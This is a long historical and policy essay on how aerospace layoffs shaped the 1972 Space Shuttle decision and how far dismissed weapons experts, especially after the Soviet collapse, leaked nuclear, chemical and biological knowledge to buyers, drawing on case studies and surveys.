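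Retraining worked well when someone first checked that jobs would be available. In one set of courses, designed around industries that seemed likely to hire, 302 of the 329 people who enrolled found work, mostly in the field they had trained for. Elsewhere, the auditors traced 20 people whose training had qualified them to teach high-school mathematics. Two were teaching mathematics and eight were unemployed, while a large school district in the same county had 25 vacancies for mathematics teachers that the Van Nuys office did not know about.

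GAO called the program "reasonably successful", which seems generous. The audit did not compare participants with similar engineers who received no help, so it cannot show how many would have found work anyway. The Labor Department itself said that most job-search contacts came through friends or the applicants' own approaches to employers. The program also created few jobs, and the economy was weak. In the same period, Physics Today reported, Senator Edward Kennedy proposed lending unemployed scientists and engineers up to 60 percent of their old salaries while they changed fields. The loans would have given them more time but would not have created jobs either.

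### How jobs entered the Shuttle decision

In September 1969 a government task group recommended sending astronauts to Mars. Nixon responded nearly six months later with a statement on space policy that merely endorsed further study of a reusable shuttle. In 1971 several people gave Nixon reasons to consider the aerospace workforce.

California politicians acted early. In a document dated 15 April, the California Space Shuttle Task Force (1971) estimated what the Shuttle would bring the state in money and contracts. A copy survives in Governor Ronald Reagan's press files. That September, North American Rockwell, which wanted to build the Shuttle, published its own study of the expected benefits to Southern California.

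Meanwhile, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget staff, was planning another large cut. On 2 August 1971 it told NASA to prepare a budget of no more than $2.835 billion for the 1973 fiscal year, down from $3.298 billion the year before. James Fletcher, NASA's administrator, warned OMB's deputy director, Caspar Weinberger, that this would end human spaceflight. Weinberger then wrote to Nixon on 12 August to oppose the cut.

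Jobs were only one part of Weinberger's case. He argued that OMB was cutting NASA's budget because it was easy to cut, and that canceling the last two Moon flights would suggest that America's best years were over. He also thought the Shuttle and a planned nuclear rocket engine would bring scientific benefits while employing "valuable (and hard-to-employ-elsewhere) scientists and engineers". Nixon wrote "I agree with Cap" in the margin. Heppenheimer recounts that in September Nixon's staff told OMB he had approved a NASA budget of $3.3 billion to $3.4 billion.

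Nixon had not yet approved the Shuttle itself, and the White House was considering other work for aerospace companies. In July his domestic policy chief, John Ehrlichman, had asked 15 federal agencies for civilian technology projects. Their proposals included high-speed trains, two-way television and offshore oil terminals. The train project involved several thousand local governments and might have conflicted with union work rules. Television interests fought over the two-way television proposal, and governors in the Northeast feared oil spills from the terminals. Nixon's senior advisers endorsed none of the projects, and by Christmas the effort was practically dead.

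The clearest document on jobs is Fletcher's 22 November letter to Jonathan Rose, a White House aide monitoring aerospace unemployment. Fletcher estimated that an early start on the Shuttle would directly employ 8,800 people by the end of 1972 and 24,000 by the end of 1973. In a 1983 interview with the space historian John Logsdon, quoted by Heppenheimer, Ehrlichman called employment "a very important consideration in Nixon's mind". He said that unemployment in the "battleground states", which could decide a presidential election, gave the space program "an importance out of proportion to its budget".

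Nixon announced the Shuttle on 5 January 1972, ten months before the election. The previous November, his aide Peter Flanigan had expected a quiet announcement, aimed mainly at the aerospace trade press, to reassure the industry while attracting little attention from critics.

### How much the jobs mattered

According to course notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the decline of the aerospace industry in California, Texas and Florida forced Nixon to approve something for NASA with an election coming. The electoral motive helps explain why he would not let human spaceflight end in 1972, but it explains much less about the program he approved.

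In December Nixon had accepted OMB's proposal for a smaller, cheaper shuttle. At a meeting on 3 January, OMB's director, George Shultz, overruled his staff and backed the full-size version NASA wanted. Three NASA officials later described what they had heard of the meeting, and none mentioned unemployment. Two recalled Shultz telephoning Oskar Morgenstern, an economist whose firm had studied the Shuttle's costs and benefits, and the third recalled him saying that the larger version would not cost much more.

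Nixon also had personal reasons. He admired astronauts, and he had fought hard for the SST partly because he thought national standing depended on such technology. When he met Fletcher on 5 January, he said the country would have to build the Shuttle even if it was not a good investment, because spaceflight was here to stay. Ehrlichman was speaking more than a decade later, so he may have exaggerated the electoral motive. But Fletcher's letter and Rose's monitoring of unemployment, both from the time, show that the White House was seriously considering jobs before the decision.

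NASA staff also tried to protect their own work through the Shuttle's design. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama had managed the development of Apollo's liquid-fuel rockets, and its director hoped the Shuttle would use a liquid-fuel booster because that would give his center more work. Klaus Heiss, who ran the economic study, said some people at NASA told him they needed something for Marshall as well as for the center in Houston.

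The contractors' technical advice followed their interests too. Boeing recommended a booster based on the rocket stage it already built, and Lockheed, a major maker of solid-fuel motors, recommended solid fuel. George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, called the recommendations "most predictable based on vested interests". But OMB had limited development spending to $5.5 billion. By March 1972, NASA estimated that development would cost $5.15 billion with solid-fuel boosters and $6.21 billion with the liquid-fuel type it had favored. Marshall's interest had influenced which designs the agency studied, but NASA chose solid fuel because it was about a billion dollars cheaper to develop.

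### Why the argument worked in 1972

The SST's cancellation shows that unemployment alone could not save a program. Congress canceled it in March 1971 even though it had Nixon's support, a government contract for two prototypes, and a developer in the city with the country's worst unemployment. By then, opponents had been campaigning against its sonic booms for four years, and the next presidential election was 20 months away. The Shuttle had critics in the Senate, but no comparable movement against it.

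The Shuttle's supporters also had better timing. The first cuts to Apollo began in 1966, when other aerospace employers were still hiring. By late 1971, engineers had few job options elsewhere and Nixon was about to seek reelection.

Geography also mattered. California had both a large aerospace workforce and many electoral votes, which gave a president much more reason to worry about unemployed engineers than if the same number had been spread evenly across the country. This concentration mattered less in Congress, where most members had no large aerospace employer to protect.

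Finally, NASA had a design ready. It and its contractors had been studying shuttles since the 1960s, so Fletcher could say how many people the program would employ and when. Ehrlichman's civilian projects began almost from nothing in July 1971 and had to be complete by the end of the year. According to Edwin Harper, a White House official, the president's staff never discussed the Shuttle and the civilian projects as alternatives. But Heppenheimer thinks money set aside for the civilian projects made it easier to approve a larger Shuttle after they failed.

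Even with these advantages, the workforce regained few of the jobs it had lost. Fletcher predicted 24,000 jobs for the end of 1973, about a tenth of the 250,000 that NASA's programs had lost between 1966 and 1971. In February 1972 Weinberger told Fletcher to plan on $3.2 billion a year for the foreseeable future, so the Shuttle had to fit within a nearly flat budget.

It also came too late to keep the Apollo teams together. According to a later commentary in The Space Review, many of the engineers the government had let go would not risk coming back when it wanted experienced aerospace engineers again in the 1980s, and the industry recruited overseas to fill part of the gap.

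## What a departing weapons expert can carry to a buyer

When a weapons expert leaves a state program, the government fears that somebody else will gain the skills it has lost. No rival gained the ability to build a Moon rocket when an Apollo engineer took a job with a highway department. American aid to former Soviet laboratories rested on the assumption that "a financially desperate weapons scientist is a proliferation risk", according to *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* (Weiner, 2011). But desperation is only one of several conditions for a leak, and some of the people who did most to spread weapons technology had good jobs.

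### The leakage chain

A leak matters only if five conditions hold. The expert must know something useful that the buyer lacks. He must be willing to sell it, or someone must force him to hand it over. He must meet a buyer, and he must get past his own state's controls. The buyer must then be able to use what the expert brings. The Pretoria study's model for South Africa has similar steps.

If K, W, M, C and U stand for the five links in that order, the chance that one particular expert leaks something usable is

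P(leak) = P(K) × P(W | K) × P(M | K, W) × P(C | K, W, M) × P(U | K, W, M, C)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(W | K) is the chance that a person is willing to sell, given that he knows something worth selling. The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Link | Illustrative probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Has knowledge the buyer lacks | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Is willing to sell it | 0.05 | 0.02 |
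| Meets a buyer | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Gets past the state's controls | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Buyer can use it | 0.20 | 0.0002 |

The result is 1 in 5,000. If a program dismissed 1,000 such people and each acted independently, the chance of at least one usable leak would be about 18 percent.

If the only buyers are groups with no laboratory of their own, the last number falls from 0.20 to 0.01 and the risk per person drops to 1 in 100,000. Even if every knowledgeable member of staff then became willing to sell, the risk would only return to 1 in 5,000. With the original staff figures and a very capable buyer (0.80 in the last row), the chance of at least one leak among the 1,000 rises to about 55 percent.

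Halving any one link halves the total. A government that pays its former experts a salary is trying to make them less willing to help a buyer, but it might reduce the total by the same amount more cheaply by making it harder for buyers to obtain equipment.

The links also tend to be correlated, so multiplying their averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of the willing experts would deal only with a foreign state, which finds them 18 percent of the time and can use 40 percent of those it finds. The other half would deal only with a terrorist group, which finds them 2 percent of the time and can use none. The average chance of meeting a buyer is 10 percent and the average chance of use is 20 percent, as in the table, and multiplying them gives 2 percent. The correct figure is 3.6 percent, because the buyer that finds more experts can also use a larger share of those it finds.

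### What supply and demand leaves out

In a briefing for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005) argued that barriers and disincentives had kept the number of actual cases of diversion from the former Soviet Union low. They argued that these obstacles are left out of the supply-and-demand model, in which unpaid experts and states that want weapons are more or less bound to trade. A poor expert may still refuse out of loyalty or fear of prison, and a willing one may not know whom to ask.

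According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a Soviet bioweapons institute, recalled in his memoir that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. The next year he approached the president of Kalmykia, a republic within Russia. He had the knowledge and was willing to work for them, but he reportedly got no reply from either.

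Parachini and colleagues also argued that the threat extends beyond scientists to skilled technicians, retirees, and key administrative and support staff. This fits poorly with the Pretoria study, which ranks engineers highest. But a buyer may need to know which companies supply a part or who in a laboratory has the right skill, and an administrator can tell him. Issues in Science and Technology points out that technicians without doctorates also acquired sensitive knowledge in the Soviet bioweapons program.

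The fourth link can hold even if the expert never goes abroad. The same article raised the possibility of "moonlighting by modem", in which a scientist keeps his job and secretly advises a foreign project by e-mail or fax. He could also sell copies of documents, and refusing him a passport would not prevent either.

All of this is hard to quantify. The Diplomat's *Spotting nuclear weapons scientists* (2011), prompted by reports that a former Soviet weapons scientist had helped Iran, observed that it can be hard to tell whether someone is a weapons expert, and even harder to tell whether he is inclined to sell his knowledge.

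### Why a lone recruit often achieves little

Part of the secret of a weapon is tacit knowledge, which a person can't simply write down or memorize. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie presents a study he and Graham Spinardi published in 1995 on how much nuclear weapons depend on such knowledge. The two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, on unclassified matters only, and compared what they heard with the histories of several national programs.

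Weapons designers said in interviews that even the best computer programs were approximations, so somebody had to judge which results to trust. A newcomer with a suitable physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook but could not because the subject was "too dynamic".

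MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that these people had a reason to stress experience, because it helped the case against a test ban. But the minority of laboratory staff who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and the computing specialists didn't either, though they might have been expected to claim that their programs were enough.

The histories of national weapons programs support the same conclusion. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at wartime Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, supplied a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb. Soviet scientists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, listed 70 people he wanted for his new laboratory and had to explain why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number.

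Britain is a closer test of what departing experts can carry, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory, hoping it would save them most of the work, but copying the bomb still took five years. In 1944, British planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to cover both reactors and weapons. By early 1952, the program had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, with over 1,000 on weapons alone. The Los Alamos veterans had not worked on every part of the job, and knowing what the finished bomb looked like was not enough to make one.

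So Britain, with twenty veterans, took longer to build a bomb than the Soviet Union, which had a spy's documents but no veterans. This doesn't mean veterans are useless, since Stalin gave his program top priority while the British program had to compete with other government bodies for skilled staff. Both countries also had to produce their own nuclear material, which takes years however good the designers are. But if twenty veterans could not save Britain the work, one recruit would hardly have done so.

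Modern equipment helps less than one might expect. Iraq bought widely from Western companies from the mid-1970s and had plenty of money and trained scientists, yet it had no nuclear weapon by 1991. An Israeli air raid in 1981 and a shortage of skilled people both set it back. Mackenzie and Spinardi note in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their study, that the Iraqis needed time to learn to operate what they had bought.

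Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs at George Mason University, argues that biological weapons are no easier for one person to pass on than nuclear weapons, even though a buyer needs no uranium and microbes multiply by themselves. She interviewed people who had worked in the Soviet and American bioweapons programs and found that success depended heavily on how managers organized the work. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she writes that the same organizational obstacles held back smaller efforts, including South Africa's and that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. Secrecy makes these obstacles worse, because people in a covert program cannot freely share what they learn. A buyer who has to hide his program therefore gets less out of an expert than the expert's old employer did.

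Her book helps explain why a buyer gains more by hiring a scientist than by stealing a document. It points out that scientists often modify a written laboratory procedure and rarely record the change, which Lynn Eden highlights in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). A new laboratory usually learns the procedure from someone who can demonstrate it. But Eden also cites research on companies which found that the hardest thing to move is the network connecting people with one another and with their tasks and tools. A scientist who has spent ten years with the same technicians and equipment therefore loses some of his competence when he leaves them.

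A badly managed weapons program can still succeed. In the Soviet Union, rigid planning and secrecy led staff to focus on following procedure and sometimes to fake results, yet the country still produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. As a superpower, it could afford waste that a small state or a terrorist group could not.

New technology may weaken the argument. Eden asked in 2016 whether it would hold for gene editing. In a podcast summarized by George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied in general terms that new tools, including AI, create problems that take new expertise to solve. AI has improved enough since then that her claim about it needs testing again.

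### The reply: small teams can learn for themselves

The same histories show that buyers can rebuild tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union, France and China all made nuclear weapons without extensive personal contact with an earlier program. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower". He concludes that it makes a program fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but probably does not stop it.

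The delay can also shrink over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. Laboratories once needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now they buy a machine and learn to run it.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, makes a much stronger claim about the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium for reactors or bombs. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or imports that export controls could block. His evidence is the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and once-secret American and British government studies. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes his estimate that a suitable plant would take "a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians". According to MIT News' *3 Questions Scott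 Kemp Rethinking Nuclear Security Efforts*, he found that today's nonproliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programs.

If Kemp is right, a buyer needs fewer people than the British experience suggests, so hiring a small group of experts looks more dangerous. But each expert matters less, because the buyer's own engineers could have managed without him. The leakage formula counts every usable transfer as a success for the buyer, even one that only saved the buyer a year. Kemp concludes that governments should pay more attention to why states want weapons.

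Kemp also studied a different task, enriching uranium, while the sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi looked mainly at designing and building the weapon, so both could be right. The two sociologists concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, and say that South Africa to some extent did this.

There is also good evidence that one person can make a large difference in the right place. In the 1930s, many physicists could not build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, from published papers alone. Dennis recounts that Merle Tuve, a leading American experimenter, hired a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory where the cyclotron was invented to make sure his own would work. Tuve's laboratory already had nearly everything else it needed. A recruit helps most when the buyer is missing only one skill, and very little when the buyer is missing all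 of them.

### Were the people who leaked unemployed?

The best-known cases do not fit the picture of a jobless scientist very well. They are well known because knowledge got through, or nearly did, so they show which links mattered but not how often dismissed experts leak.

**German rocket engineers** came closest to mass unemployment, since the state that employed them ceased to exist in May 1945. The United States took Wernher von Braun and more than a hundred colleagues to work on Army missiles. In October 1946 the Soviet Union rounded up another group and put them on trains with their families, so their willingness hardly mattered. The third and fourth links also held easily, because the buyers had occupied the country. Both buyers had large industries that could use the knowledge. Von Braun's team stayed together and eventually built Moon rockets, while Soviet officials kept their Germans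 apart from the main design work and sent them home in the 1950s.

Egypt hired a smaller group of German rocket engineers around 1960, some of whom already had research jobs in Stuttgart. The rockets flew, but the program never produced a reliable guidance system. Israeli agents threatened and attacked the engineers, West Germany drew them home with offers of other work, and most had left within a few years.

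Soviet forces captured Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, at the end of the war and put him to work on centrifuges. They let him go in 1956 without his papers, but he remembered the machine. He rebuilt it in about two years under an American government contract at the University of Virginia, which had done its own centrifuge research. Then he took his skills to West German industry. All five links held, and Soviet control of documents made little difference. Zippe was a former captive, and several institutions were eager to hire him. His success counts against any general rule that a lone recruit achieves little, though he had the support of a laboratory much like Tuve's.

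Zippe's work contributed to the centrifuges of Urenco, an enrichment company that British, Dutch and German partners founded in 1971, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had a steady job with one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors. After India's nuclear test in 1974 he offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister, and at the end of 1975 he went home with copied designs and information about suppliers. Patriotism explains his actions better than poverty does. Dutch controls failed to stop him, and Pakistan gave him the money and staff to use his knowledge.

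He later became a seller while running a major state laboratory, and his position helped him get around controls that would have stopped a junior engineer. What buyers could do with his goods depended in large part on their own ability. Iran had engineers who could build on what his network supplied. Libya reportedly ordered a complete system for making weapons, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it. One possible reason, which Eden's introduction draws from research by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, is that Libyan scientists who feared Muammar Gaddafi gave him unrealistic reports of their progress. Libya gave up the program in 2003, and some of the equipment ended up at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

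Bashiruddin Mahmood had retired from Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission and was running an Islamic charity when he met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan in August 2001 and talked with him about nuclear weapons. Pakistan's controls had not stopped him from meeting a possible buyer, but he could offer little help with designing a bomb, because his career had been in reactors and enrichment. The larger obstacle was that al-Qaeda had neither the nuclear material nor the laboratories to act on his advice. His motives seem to have been religious and political. He was not looking for a job, so an employment scheme would not have reached him.

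Salih al-Sabawi, an Iraqi engineer also known as Abu Malik, had worked at Saddam Hussein's main chemical weapons plant. According to the American military, he joined al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005 and later worked on chemical weapons for the Islamic State. He is closer to the feared case than Khan or Mahmood, because the regime he had served collapsed in 2003 and left no state to control him, although it is unclear how he earned his living before he joined the insurgents. The buyer was a movement in his own country. By 2014 it held Mosul, with its workshops and university laboratories, so it could do more with his advice than al-Qaeda could with Mahmood's. The Islamic State did make chemical weapons, but they were crude. An American-led air strike killed al-Sabawi in January 2015, about seven months before the group's first well-documented mustard gas attacks, so it must have had other people who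 could do the work by then.

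## Who left and who stayed after the Soviet collapse

The mass exodus of weapons experts from Russia that newspapers predicted in 1992 did not occur, according to *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer 2000). Glenn Schweitzer had run the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), through which foreign governments paid former Soviet weapons experts to do civilian research. By his account, tens of thousands of people left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen in Russian cities, and few sold their secrets.

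### How many people knew something dangerous

Schweitzer estimates that nearly a million scientists, engineers and technicians had made their careers in Soviet nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles to deliver them. *Conversion Challenges in Russian Nuclear Cities* (Rumyantsev and Kholodov, 2003) cites an estimate that about 75,000 people worked directly in nuclear weapons facilities. The Pretoria study's figure of 125,000 is higher, probably because the same enterprises also did civilian work such as enriching reactor fuel. The chemical program involved about 30,000 people, according to *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon* (Shalkovskyi, 2002).

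Biopreparat was a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical complex that hid much of the Soviet biological weapons program. Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, said the whole program employed about 70,000 people. Issues in Science and Technology reported that Biopreparat itself had 40,000 employees, of whom only about 9,000 were scientists or engineers.

Western officials wanted to know how many of these people had knowledge that a foreign buyer would want. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred:

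| Field | Common estimate in Washington, early 1990s | Schweitzer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 200 | 20,000 |
| Chemical and biological | 100 | 10,000 |
| Missiles and aerospace | 200 | 30,000 |
| Total | 500 | 60,000 |

The Washington experts counted people who could lead a weapons program, while Schweitzer counted people with years of hands-on experience developing and testing weapons. He argued that most countries of concern already had leaders and were looking for people to fill in technical details, especially engineers who could turn a device or a germ culture into a usable weapon. The mix of staff at South Africa's weapons plant supports his argument.

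But the 60,000 figure counts only people with useful knowledge, the first link in the leakage chain, and it has less independent support than it seems to. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) gives a core of 10,000 to 20,000 experts, plus 40,000 to 50,000 others who might interest a buyer, but the council took these numbers from the ISTC and credits Schweitzer. A higher estimate of the people at risk would have strengthened the ISTC's case for funding, although Schweitzer also knew the institutes better than most outsiders did. Rumyantsev and Kholodov cite a Russian expert who thought that 15,000 to 18,000 people, including missile experts, had crucial knowledge. That is about a third of Schweitzer's figure for the nuclear and missile fields, but still far more than Washington's 400.

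### From privilege to unpaid wages

Before the collapse, residents of the closed cities generally got free housing, higher pay and a better choice of food than other Soviet citizens, according to Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal's introduction to *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (Tikhonov, 2001). Afterward, the government stopped paying for much of this. The weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16, the closed city now called Sarov, told the National Research Council that its state budget had fallen to about a quarter of its pre-1991 level. A mid-level researcher at a Russian institute earned about $100 a month and often waited months for it. In 1997 the Sarov laboratory owed its staff 100 billion rubles in wages, more than the city's entire budget of 82 billion.

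Some institutes outside the nuclear cities fared worse. Schweitzer describes a Moscow institute, once part of the missile defense program, whose staff fell from more than 10,000 to 2,500. Even its managers went unpaid for three years, and it stayed open by renting four floors to Chinese traders selling leather jackets and furs. The bioweapons center at Obolensk lost 54 percent of its staff between 1990 and 1996, but only 28 percent of its scientists with doctorates. Some directors of bioweapons centers kept their best people and dismissed junior staff.

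Arzamas-16 shrank much less, from about 25,000 employees in the 1980s to 20,000 by the mid-1990s. Many Russian nuclear experts therefore avoided the kind of dismissals that happened in South Africa. They kept their jobs, though with little or no pay, and remained under their sites' secrecy rules. By 2002 their pay had improved, with the average wage in the nuclear industry at $233 a month, compared with an average Russian income of $146.

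### What weapons experts told Tikhonov

Valentin Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist, surveyed staff in five closed nuclear cities (Sarov, Snezhinsk, Seversk, Zarechny and Trekhgorny) and at missile enterprises in Miass, Votkinsk and Korolev. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, published the results in March 2001. The survey's summary gives percentages but no sample size, so small differences between them should not carry much weight.

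| Response | Nuclear cities | Missile enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Had to take a second job | 58% | 28% |
| Conditions had worsened since 1992 | 89% | 67% |
| Would like to work abroad (nuclear) or emigrate (missile) | 14% | 25% |

In the nuclear cities, more than 62 percent of employees earned less than $50 a month. RFE/RL (2001) mistakenly applied this figure to all eight sites. Six percent of employees there were interested in moving "any place at all". At the missile enterprises, 21 percent said they would work in another country's military complex. One respondent in the nuclear cities told Tikhonov that the main thing was to get paid, since "I will be working, not robbing or killing."

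The survey does not really support the conclusion in Carnegie's summary that there was a high potential for a significant percentage of Russia's weapons experts to sell their services to countries seeking weapons. If desperation were the main cause, the nuclear experts should have been keener to leave, because more of them reported hardship, but they were less keen. The two questions may have differed in wording, and people in closed cities may have answered more cautiously, but the comparison still does not support a simple link between poverty and willingness to leave.

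Saying yes in a survey is also much easier than taking a job abroad, which would mean finding an employer, getting a passport and perhaps leaving a family behind. If Schweitzer's 30,000 aerospace experts had been as willing to work for foreign armed forces as the missile workers told Tikhonov they were, 21 percent of them, or about 6,300 people, would have been ready to do so. But "another country" could mean a friendly one, such as Germany, and some underpaid employees may have used the survey to complain. The survey could also have understated the risk, since anyone planning to sell secrets had good reason to lie. PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* discusses a later survey, by Ball and Gerber, that also examined the effect of Western aid.

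### Most people who left science stayed in Russia

According to the National Research Council, Russia's research institutes employed close to a million scientists and engineers in 1991 and between 650,000 and 750,000 in 1994. Russian statistics cited by the Council show that slightly more than 2,000 people a year emigrated from the science sector between 1990 and 1993. At that rate, emigration explains only about 2 percent of the decline. Few emigrants in any field had advanced degrees. Of 35,000 people who left Russia in the second half of 1992, 67 held a candidate degree, roughly equivalent to a PhD, and seven held the higher Russian doctorate.

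Scientists who emigrated for ordinary reasons went mainly to Europe, including Germany, Israel and the United States. Schweitzer reports that computer programmers found suitable work easily, but many others felt lucky to get any challenging job. About 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated by the late 1990s, to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but nobody knew how many had gone to countries seeking biological weapons. Pikayev told Dawn (*Leftover nuclear nightmares*, 2001) that many scientists had left the closed cities.

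Temporary work abroad is harder to classify. In 1996, 4,084 Russian researchers were on foreign assignments. The published statistics grouped the less common destinations as "other countries". Schweitzer guessed that several hundred researchers were in places that worried Western governments, but he did not know what they were working on.

Far more scientists moved to other jobs inside Russia than emigrated. Institute directors told the National Research Council that many of their best people, especially the young, had left for business, and several said the average age of their scientific staff was now over 50. The council thought these departures did more harm to Russian science than emigration did.

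Moving away for civilian work could also weaken security. In a closed city, a commission decided how long an expert had to wait before traveling abroad. Rumyantsev and Kholodov, who worked in Snezhinsk, point out that officials could not enforce this once the expert moved away, partly because he could visit other former Soviet states without a foreign passport. Their example is NeurOK, a private company whose experts had all worked at Snezhinsk's weapons laboratory and then took better-paid jobs in Moscow. The move succeeded in employing them as civilians, but it put the whole team beyond the commission's control.

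### Known work for states seeking weapons

In 1992 a large group of missile experts from Miass tried to fly to North Korea. The authorities took them off the plane at Moscow's Sheremetyevo-2 airport. Some evidence suggests that representatives of the group had already visited North Korea to look at working and living conditions, so the group had probably considered the move carefully. Pikayev and Wolfsthal call the incident the only known attempt by a large group to leave.

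Iran recruited biologists more quietly. In December 1998 the New York Times reported that Iranian officials had offered former Soviet bioweapons scientists as much as $5,000 a month. Most refused, but scientists told the newspaper that at least five colleagues had gone to work in Iran. Two of the scientists interviewed said the Iranians had explicitly asked them to help make biological weapons. Valeriy Lipkin, deputy director of a Moscow institute, said an Iranian delegation had shown interest in genetic engineering and invited him and his colleagues to work in Tehran for a while, but his institute declined.

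This is fairly good evidence of recruitment, but weak evidence of what the recruits did. The interviewees were talking about other people, and an Iranian opposition group that named an official in charge of recruitment had reason to make the government look dangerous. Schweitzer's acquaintances in Tehran told him Washington was paranoid, although they also defended Iran's right to investigate modern weapons. Shalkovskyi concluded in a 2002 thesis that Iran and Syria had hired some Russian chemical and biological weapons experts but that the brain drain was very limited. He relied on published literature and press reports, so his conclusion adds little independent evidence.

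Vyacheslav Danilenko is the best-documented individual case. He worked for almost thirty years at Chelyabinsk-70, the weapons laboratory in Snezhinsk. From 1992 to 1996 he worked for Alit, a Ukrainian company that made nanodiamonds, according to The World's *Vyacheslav Danilenko Russian scientist denies helping Iran build bomb* (2016). Nanodiamonds are tiny industrial diamonds that form in an explosion. An implosion bomb also relies on carefully controlled explosives to squeeze its nuclear core from all sides.

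In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, reported that an unnamed foreign expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. The Washington Post identified him as Danilenko. The IAEA said he was there "ostensibly" to help develop nanodiamond production and that he also lectured on explosion physics. According to the IAEA text quoted on the blog Phronesisaical (2011), the agency had confirmed his presence in three separate ways, including by talking to him. *Russian Scientist Helped Nuclear Program?*, by Albright, Brannan and colleagues, reports that the agency also saw "strong indications" that a foreign expert had helped Iran with explosives technology relevant to a bomb.

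Danilenko did not dispute that he had worked in Iran, but he denied helping with a bomb. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, he told the IAEA that he had lectured and built a cylinder for firing explosives, which was not designed for experiments on spherical systems. He told the Russian newspaper Kommersant, "I am not a nuclear physicist", according to Dawn. An Inter Press Service article argues that the IAEA treated a real nanodiamond project as a cover story without properly investigating Danilenko's background.

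Gorwitz, in *Vyacheslav Danilenko Background Research and Proliferation Concerns*, replies that Danilenko specialized at Chelyabinsk-70 in inward-moving explosions and the instruments for measuring them, both vital to Soviet weapons. Gorwitz also worked on the Albright assessment, so the two sources are not independent. His evidence shows that Danilenko had useful knowledge and should probably have seen the danger, but it doesn't show what Danilenko taught. Both sides could be partly right, since Danilenko could have been helping with a genuine diamond project while his students applied the lessons to weapons, with or without his knowledge.

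Officials and institute directors could also pass on technology in the course of their jobs. Kommersant reported that the director of a Russian plant disease institute had led a delegation to Tehran in 1998 and given the Iranians information on using plant pathogens to destroy crops. In 1997, UN inspectors in Iraq found a document describing a deal with an official Russian delegation for a 5,000-liter fermentation vessel. The Iraqis said the vessel was for animal feed, but they had made anthrax at a similar plant. It is not known whether the vessel arrived.

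### Why there are so few known cases

Western money cannot explain why there was no exodus in 1992 and 1993, because very little of it had arrived. Russia, the United States, the European Community and Japan signed the agreement to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in November 1992, but the center did not officially open until March 1994, partly because of objections in the Russian parliament. By then, the American government had committed only $117 million of the $1.2 billion that Congress had authorized since 1992 for dismantling Soviet weapons and related work, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union* (1994).

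The main exception was the International Science Foundation, a charity founded in 1992. It soon gave more than 25,000 emergency grants of $500 to scientists in the former Soviet Union. Each grant equaled ten months' pay for someone earning $50 a month, but the foundation was helping basic researchers, not weapons experts in particular.

The promise of aid may have persuaded some people to wait. Schweitzer recalls that weapons experts and officials in Russia and the West expected the economic crisis to last only a few years. By 1999 that hope had faded, so grants could have mattered more. But higher income does not necessarily keep people at home. Sandia National Laboratories (2004) studied migration from the closed cities and found that regions with higher incomes had lost more people, perhaps because moving costs money. It recommended investment in capital and infrastructure to employ the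 experts.

A shortage of buyers doesn't fully explain why scientists stayed, either. Iran was recruiting, North Korea was prepared to take the Miass group, and in 1993 a Hong Kong company circulated a leaflet offering the services of hundreds of former Soviet rocket, missile and nuclear weapons experts. Still, sellers did not always find buyers. Igor Domaradskij's offer to the Chinese embassy, for example, went unanswered.

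The Miass case is the clearest evidence that the security services mattered, because the experts had a buyer and were already on the plane. It also shows that patriotism did not hold everyone back. But controls were not the only obstacle. Physicists in Moscow, some of whom survived by repairing video recorders, told journalists they had turned down Middle Eastern recruiters. They might have been lying, since admitting to a deal could have sent them to prison.

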